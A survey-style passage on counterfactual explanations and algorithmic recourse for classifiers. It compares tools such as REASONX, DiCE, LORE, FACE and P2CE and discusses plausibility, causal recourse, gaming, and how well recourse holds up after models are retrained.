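In tests on the Adult income data, REASONX, which uses a decision tree as a stand-in for the classifier, found nearer contrasting cases than DiCE. With three-level trees, its nearest case was 0.065 away on average, compared with 0.821 for DiCE when DiCE returned five cases. But REASONX measures the distance to the tree's boundary rather than the classifier's, so some of its cases may not have changed the classifier's answer. REASONX returned a result for 96% of the inputs, and DiCE for all of them.

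The comparison with Anchors has a similar problem. With a 95% target for both tools, REASONX's rules had a precision of 97.9% and a coverage of 69.4%, compared with 93.0% and 17.4% for Anchors. But Anchors explained every case, while REASONX's three-level trees explained only 70%. REASONX gives no rule where its tree's prediction is uncertain, so its averages leave out cases that may be harder to explain.

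REASONX requires users to write conditions in code, and State and colleagues intend it for developers. They haven't yet tested it with users. Their paper ends with a fictional conversation in which a developer asks the tool questions in plain English, which it can't yet process.

### Choosing a tool

| Tool | Who chooses the term to test | Contrasting cases | What the answer describes |
|---|---|---|---|
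| GENME | the program, from opposites the user lists | recorded | the learned rules themselves |
| DECE | the user states the rule, and the program tests every feature | invented | the classifier |
| LORE | the program, by fewest changes | invented, and summed up as rules | a stand-in tree |
| REASONX | the user, through conditions | invented, as single cases or whole regions | a tree, which may be the classifier or a stand-in |

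A person who wants to check a rule from another source, such as Anchors, needs DECE or REASONX, because GENME and LORE explain only the rules they generate. DECE is easier for someone who doesn't know which term of the rule to doubt, since it tests them all. REASONX suits a precise question, and it can prove that a term is redundant if the classifier is itself a decision tree.

Recorded cases are known to be possible, but the records may not include the case that would expose a faulty term in the rule. Billy's records showed little difference between men and women, and only invented applicants revealed it. But invented cases can be unrealistic, like Emma's patients with no blood pressure.

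If LORE or REASONX uses a decision tree that approximates the classifier to propose a contrasting case showing that a term in a rule matters, a single query to the classifier can confirm it. If REASONX finds no such case in the tree, that alone doesn't justify dropping the term, because the classifier may behave differently from the tree.

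## Whether a contrasting case must be realistic

A search for the nearest contrasting case can return a person who could not exist. Suppose a third lender uses only age and years of employment, and approves any applicant whose score is zero or above:

score = 0.04 × years employed + 0.01 × age − 1.4

An applicant aged 20 with one year of employment scores −1.16, so the lender refuses. Another 29 years of employment would bring the score to zero, but the contrasting case would then be a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. If both features have a deviation of 10 years, this case is 2.9 away from the applicant. If nobody starts work before 16, the nearest case that could exist is a 41-year-old with 25 years of employment, which is 4.5 away.

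The search can return an applicant too young to have worked the 30 years listed, because the distance adds up the change in each feature separately and doesn't account for which values occur together. Raising the applicant's age to match would increase the distance and barely raise the score. The classifier still produces an output for such a case, but the training data contained nobody like it, so the output is an extrapolation from a formula fitted to other people.

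Popular programs do return unrealistic cases. In an example from de Oliveira and colleagues, a classifier predicts a low income for someone who works 30 hours a week. The program DiCE returned four contrasting cases, and in two of them the person works 97 hours a week.

### Measures of plausibility

The simplest measure of plausibility is the distance from a contrasting case to recorded cases of its new class. Some researchers measure the distance to only the nearest recorded case. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, use the average distance to a sample of recorded cases, because the nearest one might be unusual. But averaging can give a better score to a case that is far from every recorded one. If approved applicants form three equal, tight groups at the corners of a triangle with sides of 10,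 a case inside one group has an average distance of 6.7. A case in the empty centre of the triangle has an average distance of 5.8, so it would count as more plausible.

A density estimate avoids this, because it measures how crowded the data is around a particular point. Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a search that uses one:

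minimise d(x, x′), provided that x′ is in the desired class and p̂(x′) ≥ δ

Here p̂ is the estimated density of the desired class, and δ is the lowest density allowed, which someone has to choose. The true density is usually unknown, so a program has to estimate it, for example by fitting a mixture of a few Gaussian distributions to the data.

Requiring contrasting cases to be realistic can rule out every explanation. In *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations*, Černý, Němeček and colleagues (2025) explain recommendations by finding past interactions, such as reviews, without which an item would drop out of a user's top five or ten. On data from Yelp, the shortest explanations removed 1.65 interactions on average. The average rose to 2.71 when the search gave some weight to likelihood, and to 4.16 when it required every contrasting case to be at least as likely as the median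 user. Under that requirement, the search failed to find 14% of the explanations, and with two other ways of estimating likelihood it found none. In nearly all such failures across the study's datasets, a solver proved that no solution existed. The median was a strict threshold, since half of the users it came from would fall below it.

A contrasting case can also be close to recorded cases and still get its class only because of a quirk in the classifier. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, show a random forest that assigns one class to a small pocket inside another class's region, although the pocket contains no training cases of the class assigned to it. They call a contrasting case justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case of its new class without crossing the decision boundary. A case in the pocket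 is not justified, because every path out crosses the boundary.

They test the neighbourhood of an original case as follows.

1. Find the nearest training case that the classifier correctly puts in another class. Its distance sets the radius of the neighbourhood.
2. Fill the neighbourhood with random cases and keep those that get the other class.
3. Link any two that are closer than a small distance ε (epsilon). Chains of links stand in for continuous paths.
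4. Count a case as justified if a chain links it to the training case. For the others, widen the area to take in the next training case and try again, until their group either joins one or stops growing.

The table's first two columns of figures show how often this test found unjustified cases. For the last three columns, Laugel and colleagues checked what three programs returned for only those original cases with at least 25% unjustified cases nearby. One program, HCLS, searches within a maximum distance for the case most likely to be in the other class. The team modified another, LORE, to return cases instead of rules.

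| Data and classifier | Original cases with unjustified cases nearby | Average share unjustified | Justified: HCLS | Justified: Growing Spheres | Justified: LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 0.05% | 63% | 63% | 70% |
| Half-moons (artificial), random forest | 37% | 7.0% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 16.0% | 86% | 84% | 100% |
| Boston housing, support vector classifier | 29% | 6.1% | 95% | 93% | 100% |
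| Reoffending, random forest | 81% | 26.6% | 94% | 94% | 98% |

Unjustified cases were common, but the programs returned fewer of them than random choice would have. On the housing and reoffending data, at least 84% of their results were justified, in neighbourhoods where at most 75% of random choices would have been. Laugel and colleagues suggest that HCLS and LORE did well because they tend to pick cases farther from the original. The iris figures are hard to reconcile with each other, since with an average of 0.05%, almost no flowers could have 25% or more.

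The test also fails to rule out the 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. The third lender's approvals form a single region, so a path leads from that impossible applicant to any real one the lender approved. Logistic regression and other classifiers that draw one straight boundary, like the third lender's, never have unjustified contrasting cases. A case in a pocket can also describe an ordinary person, so the test doesn't establish whether a case is realistic.

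### Searches that stay near the data

*FACE* (Poyiadzi and colleagues, 2019) considers both the density of the data and the connections between cases. It returns only recorded cases, choosing the one that is easiest to reach from the original case through other recorded cases.

1. Treat every recorded case as a point, and join points that are close together.
2. Remove any joins that break the user's conditions, such as one that would lower someone's age.
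3. Give each remaining join a cost, which rises with its length and falls with the density of the data along it.
4. List the recorded cases that get the desired class with enough confidence and lie in a dense enough region.
5. Find the cheapest path from the original case to any case on the list.

*Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) scores a path by multiplying its length by the negative logarithm of the density, with lower scores preferred. Suppose one approved applicant is 3 units away across a nearly empty region with a density of 0.001, and another is 4.5 units away through a region with a density of 0.2. The paths score 3 × 6.9 = 20.7 and 4.5 × 1.6 = 7.2, so the method returns the more distant applicant.

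Methods can also differ in how strictly a path must keep to the data. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) compares a rule that requires sufficient density at every point along a join with a looser one that requires only sufficient average density. The looser rule lets a path cross a gap if the rest of the join is crowded. FACE limits the length of each join. The implementation that *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) describes stores an entry for every pair of recorded cases, which makes memory a practical obstacle. The Adult data has about 48,000 people, which makes 2.3 billion entries, so the program works from a sample.

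Each step on a FACE path is a different person, and the method assumes that one person could pass from each step to the next. For the third lender's applicant, the path would run through people in their twenties and thirties to someone of about 41. Such a path makes the endpoint realistic, but it doesn't show that a person can make the change.

P2CE, the branch-and-bound search of de Oliveira and colleagues, can generate cases that are not in the recorded data, but it rejects outliers. It detects them with an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that split the recorded cases until each is separated from the rest. Unusual cases take fewer splits to separate. P2CE can also check a partly built case by following both branches of a tree wherever a feature has no value yet, so it can abandon a combination of changes when no further change would make the case plausible.

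Checking plausibility during the search gives different results from discarding outliers at the end. A case with one feature too extreme to be plausible may become plausible when another feature changes too, as the 20-year-old's case does when the age is raised. A program that stopped at the nearest case and then discarded it as an outlier would return no result.

The team compared P2CE with its predecessor, MAPOCAM, which has no plausibility check. For 50 people from the Adult data and a logistic regression model, the check cut the share of outliers from 16% to 2% and raised the average distance by 24%. It made little difference to either figure on data about Taiwanese credit card customers. The next table shows results for neural networks when the programs searched for sets of cases that did well on three distances at once. Quality ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

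| Data | Outliers: MAPOCAM | Outliers: DiCE | Outliers: P2CE | Quality: MAPOCAM | Quality: DiCE | Quality: P2CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 14% | 20% | 5% | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Taiwanese credit | 11% | 93% | 1% | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Adult income | 58% | 87% | 11% | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

P2CE made its counterfactuals plausible with very little loss of quality. The comparison favours P2CE, however, because it used another isolation forest to detect outliers, though one of an improved type and trained on separate data. A density estimate or a human reader might have reached different results from both forests. The second forest was also set to treat 5% of real people as outliers, so counterfactuals with a 5% outlier rate are about as plausible as real people by this measure.

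For the person who worked 30 hours a week, P2CE returned three cases, none of them an outlier. In one, the person worked 52 hours a week. In another, they had a degree. In the third, they worked 36 hours a week and had a capital gain of $7,520. In all three, the person had also got married.

### Adversarial examples

Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues point out that, because nothing in the search ensures a plausible result, the closest counterfactuals resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier.

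Altmeyer and colleagues demonstrate this with a small neural network that recognises over 90% of handwritten digits correctly. Starting from an image of a nine, they used three methods to find a contrasting image that the network would label a seven. The network labelled all three results as sevens with high confidence. The image from Wachter's method was almost indistinguishable from the original nine. A second method, by Schut and colleagues, adapts an existing attack on classifiers and looks for confident predictions, and its image looked like an adversarial example. The third, REVISE, searches only among images that a separate model trained on digits can generate, and its image looked much more like a seven.

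Researchers have proposed several ways to tell counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues relied on the number of changed features, which is usually larger in an attack. But the attack that Schut and colleagues adapted can also change only a few features, so a small number of changes doesn't rule out an attack. Plausibility works better for the digits, where it separates the third image from the first two. Checking for a justified path may not work at all, because early experiments by Laugel and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are justified too.

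Another difference is whether the classifier is wrong. The first image is still a nine, so the attack has exposed a mistake when the classifier labels it "seven". A loan decision often has no correct answer independent of the lender's rule. If a lender approves an applicant whose debt is £10 lower, nobody can tell from the application that it should have been refused. For classifiers like these, the same contrasting case can be an explanation for the applicant and an attack for someone who wants to cheat the lender.

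### What a realism constraint can hide

Advocates of realistic cases argue that unrealistic ones describe behaviour the classifier will never show in use. Laugel and colleagues give the example of a physician using a diagnostic tool, for whom an explanation that matches no existing medical case would be useless and possibly dangerous. Similarly, few loan applicants would learn anything useful from being told that they would have been approved if they were 20 years old with 30 years of employment, since nobody can be both.

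However, a classifier can receive an impossible applicant as input. If a clerk types 30 instead of 3, for example, the third lender's classifier will approve the loan. A developer who wants to find such faults needs to see the unrealistic cases.

Altmeyer and colleagues object that when a separate model determines which cases are realistic, the explanation may describe what that model learned about the data instead of what the classifier learned. Suppose a fourth lender ignores age and approves anyone with 30 years of employment. For a 20-year-old applicant, the nearest approved case changes only employment, which correctly shows that age has no effect. The nearest approved case that could actually exist is a 46-year-old, because nobody younger has worked for 30 years. An applicant who saw that case might well conclude that the lender discriminates by age, even though the age changed only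 because the case had to be possible.

Altmeyer and colleagues call a contrasting case faithful if it is consistent with what the classifier has learned about its new class. To measure this, they start from random inputs and adjust them, with some added noise, to raise the classifier's score for that class. This produces examples that the classifier treats as typical of the class. Unfaithfulness is the contrasting case's average distance from these examples, and implausibility is its average distance from recorded cases. Their program, ECCCo, looks for cases that are close to the original, typical according to the classifier's scores, and unlikely to leave the classifier uncertain about their class. The table gives results for California house prices; lower figures are better.

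| Classifier | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural networks | Wachter's | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Networks also trained to generate realistic data | Wachter's | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The most faithful cases were the least plausible with ordinary networks, but with networks that had learned what realistic data looks like, REVISE and ECCCo were about equally faithful and both returned fairly plausible cases. The conflict between faithfulness and plausibility therefore comes largely from the classifier. If a method without a realism constraint returns nonsense, that is evidence that the classifier has learned something odd, which a constraint would hide.

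ECCCo directly optimises the scores that define faithfulness, so it should score best on that measure, yet its lead for ordinary networks was under 10%. An ordinary classifier learns only to separate classes, not to recognise typical members, so inputs that raise its score may reveal little about how it handles real cases. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo's counterfactuals are plausible if and only if the classifier has learned realistic explanations. But for the simple digit network, which they describe as vulnerable, a variant of ECCCo that first compresses the data scored almost as well as REVISE on plausibility.

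Faithfulness in this sense is different from accuracy about the decision, since the classifier did assign the new class to every contrasting case in the comparison. Both sides of the dispute are therefore choosing among true statements about the classifier. The better choice depends on whether the reader wants to know what the classifier does or what would happen to people like them.

### Impossible cases in the test of a rule

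Whether a counterexample to a rule must be realistic depends on what the rule describes. "Every input with high debt and no guarantor gets a refusal" describes a function, so any input can refute it, even one that matches no possible person. If the rule is instead that the lender refuses everyone with high debt and no guarantor, the counterexample must be a possible person.

Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, treat impossible inputs as cases whose class doesn't matter. If doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, the rule "if the patient takes A and does not take B" can be shortened to "if the patient takes A", because only a patient taking both drugs could show that the second condition matters, and there are no such patients.

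The first lender, which approves applicants with a steady income and low debt or with a guarantor, shows how this changes the test of terms. Suppose the lender sends anyone with a steady income, low debt and no guarantor to another department. The classifier then never receives (1,1,0). For the refused applicant (1,0,0), the results are:

| | All eight inputs | Without (1,1,0) |
|---|---|---|
| Witness for "debt is high" | (1,1,0) | none |
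| Minimal sufficient rule | high debt and no guarantor | no guarantor |
| Minimal change sets | {debt}, {guarantor} | {guarantor} |

Only one input made the debt term necessary, and with that input gone, the term is redundant. The same input was the only counterexample to the shorter rule, "if there is no guarantor, then refuse", so that rule is now sufficient.

A constraint that rules out impossible inputs can only remove counterexamples to a rule, so every sufficient rule stays sufficient. Gorji and Rubin prove that each such rule has a version, with the same terms or fewer, that is minimal under the constraint. Both results hold only if the search ignores impossible inputs. If a program counts them as members of the other class, each becomes a possible counterexample, and the rules need extra terms to exclude them.

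A rule with fewer terms can cover fewer people. In data on head injuries, Gorji and Rubin found a rule with four terms: the patient is not in age group 6, is not in age group 7, and meets two conditions on motor response and pupils. Each patient belongs to exactly one age group, so "is in age group 1" could replace the first two terms. The new rule is shorter, but it leaves out patients in groups 2 to 5.

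Change sets tend to grow under constraints, because changing one feature may force a change to another. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) measured how constraints affect the average sizes of the smallest rules and change sets for boosted trees. They used constraints that a program extracted from the data, such as "if someone is a husband, they are married".

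| Data | Features in rule, before | After | Features in change set, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 3.91 | 3.09 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Bad loans (Lending Club) | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| Reoffending (recidivism) | 6.04 | 4.04 | 1.17 | 1.67 |

On the income data, more than 40% of the average rule served only to exclude combinations that the constraints already rule out. In the 2019 audit of Anchors, exceptions of that kind counted against a rule. Yu and colleagues report that the estimated correctness of explanations from Anchors, LIME and SHAP can improve significantly when a solver must respect the constraints.

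These results depend on the constraints being correct. One worked example assumes that a man who does not live in a family is separated, which fits a sample of six people but is false of any bachelor who lives alone. The extracted constraints held for over 99% of unseen cases on average, but there were about 2,000 constraints per dataset, so even rare failures could exclude a fair number of real people. A rule might then be wrong about those people without anyone noticing. A constraint that follows from the meaning of the features, such as a limit on employment given someone's age, is much safer than one that merely fits the records.

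Low density is an even weaker reason to exclude a case. Someone with an unusual combination of features can still apply for a loan. If they satisfy a rule but the classifier gives them the other class, the rule is not sufficient across all people, even though one such person hardly lowers its precision.

If a search for a contrasting case returns an impossible one, it has not settled whether the term matters for people who could exist. There may be another contrasting case that is possible, so the search has to run again with impossible cases excluded. If it covers every possible case and finds no contrast, the term is redundant for classifying people, although the function still depends on it for impossible inputs.

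Constraints can also produce a rule that holds for every case that can occur but badly misrepresents how the classifier works. Yu and colleagues give a formal example that fits a lender who approves anyone with at least two of three advantages: a steady income, low debt and a guarantor. Suppose staff let someone without a guarantor apply only if they have both a steady income and low debt. Then "if there is no guarantor, approve" is a minimal sufficient rule. It holds for everyone who can apply, even though the classifier never treats the lack of a guarantor as an advantage.

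Yu and colleagues also describe a way to warn readers that a rule depends on certain constraints. After finding a rule, their program removes the constraints one at a time, checks whether the rule is still sufficient, and lists the constraints that the rule needs. If the staff's policy were printed beside the rule about guarantors, a reader could see that the rule is sufficient only because of how the staff screen applications.

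## Whether acting on a counterfactual explanation changes the decision

A contrasting case can describe an ordinary person the applicant can never become. The third lender's nearest realistic case for its 20-year-old applicant with one year of employment was a 41-year-old with 25 years of employment, who must have started work at 16. This applicant started at 19 and will have at most 22 years of employment at 41, which is too few for approval. Even with no break in employment, the applicant will not be approved until about age 43.

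In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) distinguish plausible cases, which could be true of someone, from feasible actions, which the person concerned can perform. Recourse is a course of action that can get a person a better decision later. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that recourse concerns future decisions, whereas someone who contests a decision wants that decision revoked.

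### Permitted changes and their cost

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, sort features by how a person can change them. Age is fixed because nobody can choose to change it. People can earn a doctorate but not lose one. The number of credit cards can go up or down, but only in whole numbers. Ustun and colleagues also rule out some changes that people could make but a lender should not count on, such as getting married.

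Their program solves this problem for each refused person:

minimise cost(a; x), provided that f(x + a) is the desired class and a is in A(x)

Here x is the person's features, a is a set of changes to them, and A(x) is the set of changes this person may make. For classifiers that add up weighted features, the program works as follows.

1. List the permitted new values of each changeable feature, with a cost for each.
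2. Let a solver pick one value per feature or leave the feature alone.
3. Require the new score to reach the threshold for approval.
4. Return the cheapest combination, or a proof that no permitted combination works.

The lender scores applicants as 0.04 × income − 0.05 × debt − 1, with income and debt in thousands of pounds. The refused applicant, with an income of 50 and a debt of 30, scores −0.5. Suppose this person can raise income by at most 10, which adds 0.4 to the score, and cut debt by at most 5, which adds 0.25. Neither change is enough alone, but together they add 0.65, which is enough for approval. If income could rise by only 5, the best achievable score would be −0.05, and the solver would prove that the applicant has no recourse.

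Failing to find an action that would change the decision doesn't prove that none exists. The proof by Ustun and colleagues works only if the classifier is linear. For other classifiers, they suggest approximating the classifier near the person's case, which may reveal an action but can't rule one out.

The program can also list alternatives. After each solution, it excludes that combination of features and solves again. In one of the paper's examples, a person denied credit by a model gets five options.

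| | Most recent payment | Months with zero balance, of the last six | Months with low spending, of the last six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current values | $0 | 1 | 6 |
| Option 1 | $790 | – | – |
| Option 2 | $515 | 2 | – |
| Option 3 | – | 4 | – |
| Option 4 | $775 | – | 5 |
| Option 5 | $500 | 2 | 5 |

For lists like this, the difficulty assigned to raising a feature depends on how much the change shrinks the share of people above the new value. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income halves that share, while moving from the 50th to the 55th cuts it by a tenth, so the first move counts as much harder.

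Ustun and colleagues also use the program to audit whole models. They measure the difficulty of changing a decision by the largest percentile shift required in any one feature. A difficulty of 0.25 means that every permitted action that would change the decision moves some feature by at least 25 percentile points. Using data on 30,000 credit card customers, they trained models with increasingly strong penalties for using many features. As the penalty grew, the error rate barely changed, but some people lost all recourse, and the median difficulty rose from 0.20 to 0.39. The cause was a feature recording whether someone had ever defaulted, because no one can undo a past default. A lender could record recent defaults instead.

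In a second audit, they trained a credit model on data that excluded everyone under 35, as can happen when young adults have too little credit history to appear in the data. The median cost for young adults was 0.66 under this model and 0.14 under one trained on everyone.

All these results depend on a sensible list of permitted changes. The second audit treated everything except age and number of dependants as changeable. The advice for a 28-year-old included cutting the number of payments made 30 to 59 days late from one to zero, though no one can erase a late payment at will. It also included raising the number made 60 to 89 days late from zero to one, which would help produce a favourable prediction, though the lender would presumably object to it.

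### Features are not actions

People can change features only indirectly, by changing jobs, working longer hours or waiting. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that explanations usually leave out this link between actions and features. Someone advised to increase their income, for instance, could ask for a raise, take on more hours or find a new employer, and these actions affect the other features differently.

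Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income (in thousands) plus twice their years in the current job comes to at least 60. An applicant with an income of 46 and five years in the job scores 56, and is told that an income of 50 would have been enough. If the applicant moves to a job that pays 52, the years in the job go back to zero and the score falls to 52. The applicant would reach 60 by staying another year and getting a raise of only 2. The explanation gave a higher income than the applicant would need after another year in the same job, and it didn't mention that changing jobs could lower the score. Wachter and colleagues suggested calculating a change of income together with a change of career, but their search cannot do this.

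The effort a change takes also differs between people. A raise may take one person a conversation and another six months of exhausting work. If the second person could also qualify by staying in the job for those six months, waiting would be better. Choudhury and colleagues found such differences when they asked people which changes they would rather make. A distance scaled by the spread of the data assigns a given change the same difficulty for everyone.

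Changes also have effects outside the model. Someone who needs a new employer's health insurance won't stay in their current job just to build up years of employment for a loan. A higher income has many other benefits, so it may be the better choice even if the program ranks it below another change.

Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender could tailor its advice only by learning about the applicant's health, family and plans, which would invade the applicant's privacy. If the lender instead offers many options or an interactive tool, it may eventually reveal the whole model. Asking applicants to choose between a few pairs of changes, as Choudhury and colleagues did, seems a reasonable compromise, since the lender learns which changes an applicant finds hard but not why.

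The lender also chooses which outcome its advice is meant to achieve. Loans come at different interest rates, and the changes that would get an applicant a high-rate loan may not be enough for a low-rate one. An applicant who is told only how to get approved might never learn that a better rate was possible, and the lender has an incentive to base its advice on the rate that earns it the most.

### When one change causes another

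Karimi and colleagues turn part of this objection into a calculation. Suppose approval requires

income + 2 × savings ≥ 100,

and people save in proportion to what they earn, so that savings = 0.3 × income. A person with an income of 50 has savings of 15 and scores 80. A search that treats the features as separate holds savings at 15 and calls for 20 more income. But each extra pound of income also adds 30p to savings, which count double, so it raises the score by 1.6 rather than 1. An increase of 20/1.6 = 12.5 is enough. The person then has an income of 62.5 and savings of 18.75, and scores exactly 100.

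In the paper's own example, which has the same structure but different numbers, the required raise falls from $25,000 to $10,000. Ignoring causes can also make advice fail outright. A team growing rice might move its paddy to higher ground because a counterfactual recommends more altitude, but the lower temperature there would cancel the benefit. The applicant who sold a van to repay a debt made the same kind of mistake, because selling it also ended a steady income.

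Karimi and colleagues use a structural causal model to predict how an action would affect one person. The model is a set of equations that give each feature as a function of its causes and a term, specific to that person, for everything unobserved. The calculation has three steps, shown here for someone with an income of 50 and savings of 18.

1. Work out the personal term. The equation predicts savings of 15, so this person has 3 more than expected.
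2. Set the feature that the person acts on, here income, to its new value.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it and keep the personal term, so that savings = 0.3 × income + 3.

This person scores 86 and needs 14/1.6 = 8.75 more income. The program searches for the action that takes the least effort and whose predicted result gets the desired class. It counts only the effort of what the person does directly, so the extra savings add nothing to the total.

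In general, acting on an ordinary counterfactual is sure to change the decision only if the features it changes do not affect others. If they do, the person could hold the other features fixed, but that may take additional effort. In the income example, the person would have to deliberately avoid saving.

Karimi and colleagues used German credit data to compare a search that ignores causes with one that accounts for them. For a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938, the first search's recommendation was to wait six years. The causal search's was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. Across 50 refused applicants, the actions that ignored causes took 39% more effort on average for one classifier and 65% more for another. These estimates assume that the causal equations, which the researchers fitted to the data themselves, are correct.

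The true equations relating a person's features are rarely known. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that when an action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee its result without these equations, however much data they collect. This is because two causal models can agree on all possible data and still disagree about an individual. For example, suppose a hidden number u is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and after a certain action, some feature equals u according to one model and 10 − u according to the other. Both models predict the same spread of values across a population, so no experiment can tell them apart. But for a person whose u is 0, one model predicts 0 and the other predicts 10. Deciding between them would require observing the same person both with and without the action.

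Karimi and colleagues therefore look for actions that will probably change the decision. If the form of the equations relating the features is partly known, they average over many versions of the equations that fit the data. If only the direction of each causal link is known, they use an action's average effect on similar people. Both methods still need a correct diagram of which features cause which.

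A wrong causal model can be worse than none. In the savings example, if the person saves only 20% of any extra income, the recommended raise of 12.5 adds just 2.5 to savings, and the score reaches only 97.5. The raise of 20, calculated without a causal model, would have been larger than necessary, but it would have worked as long as savings didn't fall. A cautious adviser should rely on a causal effect only if there is good evidence for it.

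### Pleasing the classifier without improving

The same applicant could get the loan more easily by borrowing 10 from a relative the week before reapplying, which would bring savings to 25 and the score to 100. The lender would approve the loan, although the applicant would be no more likely to repay it.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, which is a better decision, from improvement, which is a better underlying state. An action that brings acceptance without improvement is gaming. In their example, a hospital uses a model to admit visitors who are unlikely to have Covid. A visitor can take cough drops, which change the prediction by hiding a symptom but don't affect the infection, or get vaccinated, which lowers the actual risk. Causal recourse of the kind Karimi and colleagues proposed doesn't prevent gaming,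 because it models how the features affect one another but leaves out the condition the classifier is meant to predict.

König and colleagues add it. Their method looks for the cheapest action that gives the person a high enough chance, γ (gamma), of real improvement, so it recommends changes only to causes of the outcome. If the classifier is as accurate as its information allows, and the causal assumptions hold, improvement also brings acceptance, with a probability of at least

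(γ − t)/(1 − t)

where t is the probability the classifier requires for approval. With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, this is 0.9. The guarantee applies on average to people who share the features that the action leaves alone, not to each individual.

The team simulated 200 people at a time on four datasets with known causal models. On three of the datasets, people could easily game the model, and almost nobody who followed ordinary counterfactuals or causal recourse improved. For people whom a model had rated as junior programmers, both methods recommended only changes to their profiles on GitHub, a code-sharing site, such as adding more commits (recorded changes to code). The new method recommended a degree or more experience. On the fourth dataset, every feature was a cause of the outcome, and about half of those who followed causal recourse improved, since it recommended only enough change to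 pass a threshold of 50%.

A degree takes far more effort than a batch of commits, so an applicant who only wants the job may well prefer to game the model. König and colleagues concede that gaming a model can be justified when it serves a morally questionable purpose. They also acknowledge that a company could give GitHub activity less weight, but its model would be less accurate, because activity is a good sign of skill when nobody manipulates it.

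### When many people follow the advice

Gaming a classifier tends to stop working once many people do it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that advises rejected programmers to be more active on GitHub. Free tools can generate daily commits automatically. If enough applicants use them, activity no longer indicates skill, and when the company retrains its model on the new applications, the model gives activity little or no weight. Applicants who followed the advice are then rejected again. A master's degree should still count in an applicant's favor after retraining, because earning one teaches people something.

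Even getting a degree does not always lead to acceptance. In another of the paper's examples, half of all applicants have a degree, and their capacity for independent work is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Applicants with a degree are qualified if their capacity is over 0.45, and the rest need over 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, while those without one are active only if they are qualified. The company accepts any group in which at least half are qualified. It therefore accepts everyone with a degree, since 55% of them are qualified, and rejects everyone who has neither a degree nor GitHub activity.

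Those rejected applicants all score below 0.55. If they earn degrees, only the 18% who score between 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified. Once these new graduates make up a fifth of the training data, the qualified share of all active graduates falls to 43%, and the retrained model rejects all of them, including people it would have accepted before. An adviser who relied on the success rate of graduates in general would have recommended a degree, but working out the chances for this group would have shown that a degree seldom helps its members.

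König and colleagues prove that, if no hidden factor affects several of the variables at once, retraining can undo recourse in only two ways. First, people may change a feature that is an effect of the outcome, as GitHub activity is an effect of skill. Second, the decision or the advice may depend on such an effect, as in the example of the degrees, so that the people who act differ in ways their new features don't reveal. Under several common assumptions about the causal equations, only the first can undo recourse.

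They then simulated retraining the model with a third of the new data coming from people who had followed advice. In a simulation of first-year college grades, the retrained model's acceptance rate for people who had followed counterfactuals or ordinary causal recourse was nearly 80% lower than the original model's. The rate did not fall for people who had followed improvement-focused advice, either there or in five artificial settings. The researchers deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the experiment measures the damage gaming does but not how often real counterfactuals recommend it.

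### When the lender updates the model

Models also change for other reasons. A lender may retrain its model after a recession, correct its data or start to serve another region. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) covers all three kinds of change and reports how many of an old model's recommendations a new model would reject. The table gives the results for bail decisions, where the new model used data from a later period.

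| Classifier | Recommendations tested | Share that failed under the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5,592 | 96.6% |
| Support vector machine | 6,108 | 3.05% |
| Random forest | 4,435 | 0.05% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 1,459 | 0% |

Almost everyone who acted on a counterfactual explanation from the old logistic regression model would have been refused again by its replacement. No one could have predicted this from the models' accuracy. The old model was right 94% of the time on both the old and the new data, and the replacement was right 95.4% of the time on the new data.

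This may be because the nearest contrasting case lies on the decision boundary or just past it, so a small shift of the boundary in the wrong direction is enough to reverse its classification. If the lender that scores income and debt changed the constant in its formula from −1 to −1.02, the applicant who had raised income to exactly 62.5 would score −0.02 and be rejected. With a single straight boundary, as in logistic regression, one such shift can invalidate nearly every recommendation at once. The applicant could guard against this by aiming for 65, which would still qualify with any constant down to −1.1, but this would require a larger raise.

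Retraining on the same data can have a similar effect. In the 2022 simulations, König and colleagues found that following ordinary counterfactuals or causal recourse was unlikely to produce the intended decision from other models of about the same accuracy, while improvement-focused advice worked nearly as well as before. They argue that any accurate model should respond to a real improvement, whereas the quirks that other advice can exploit differ from model to model.

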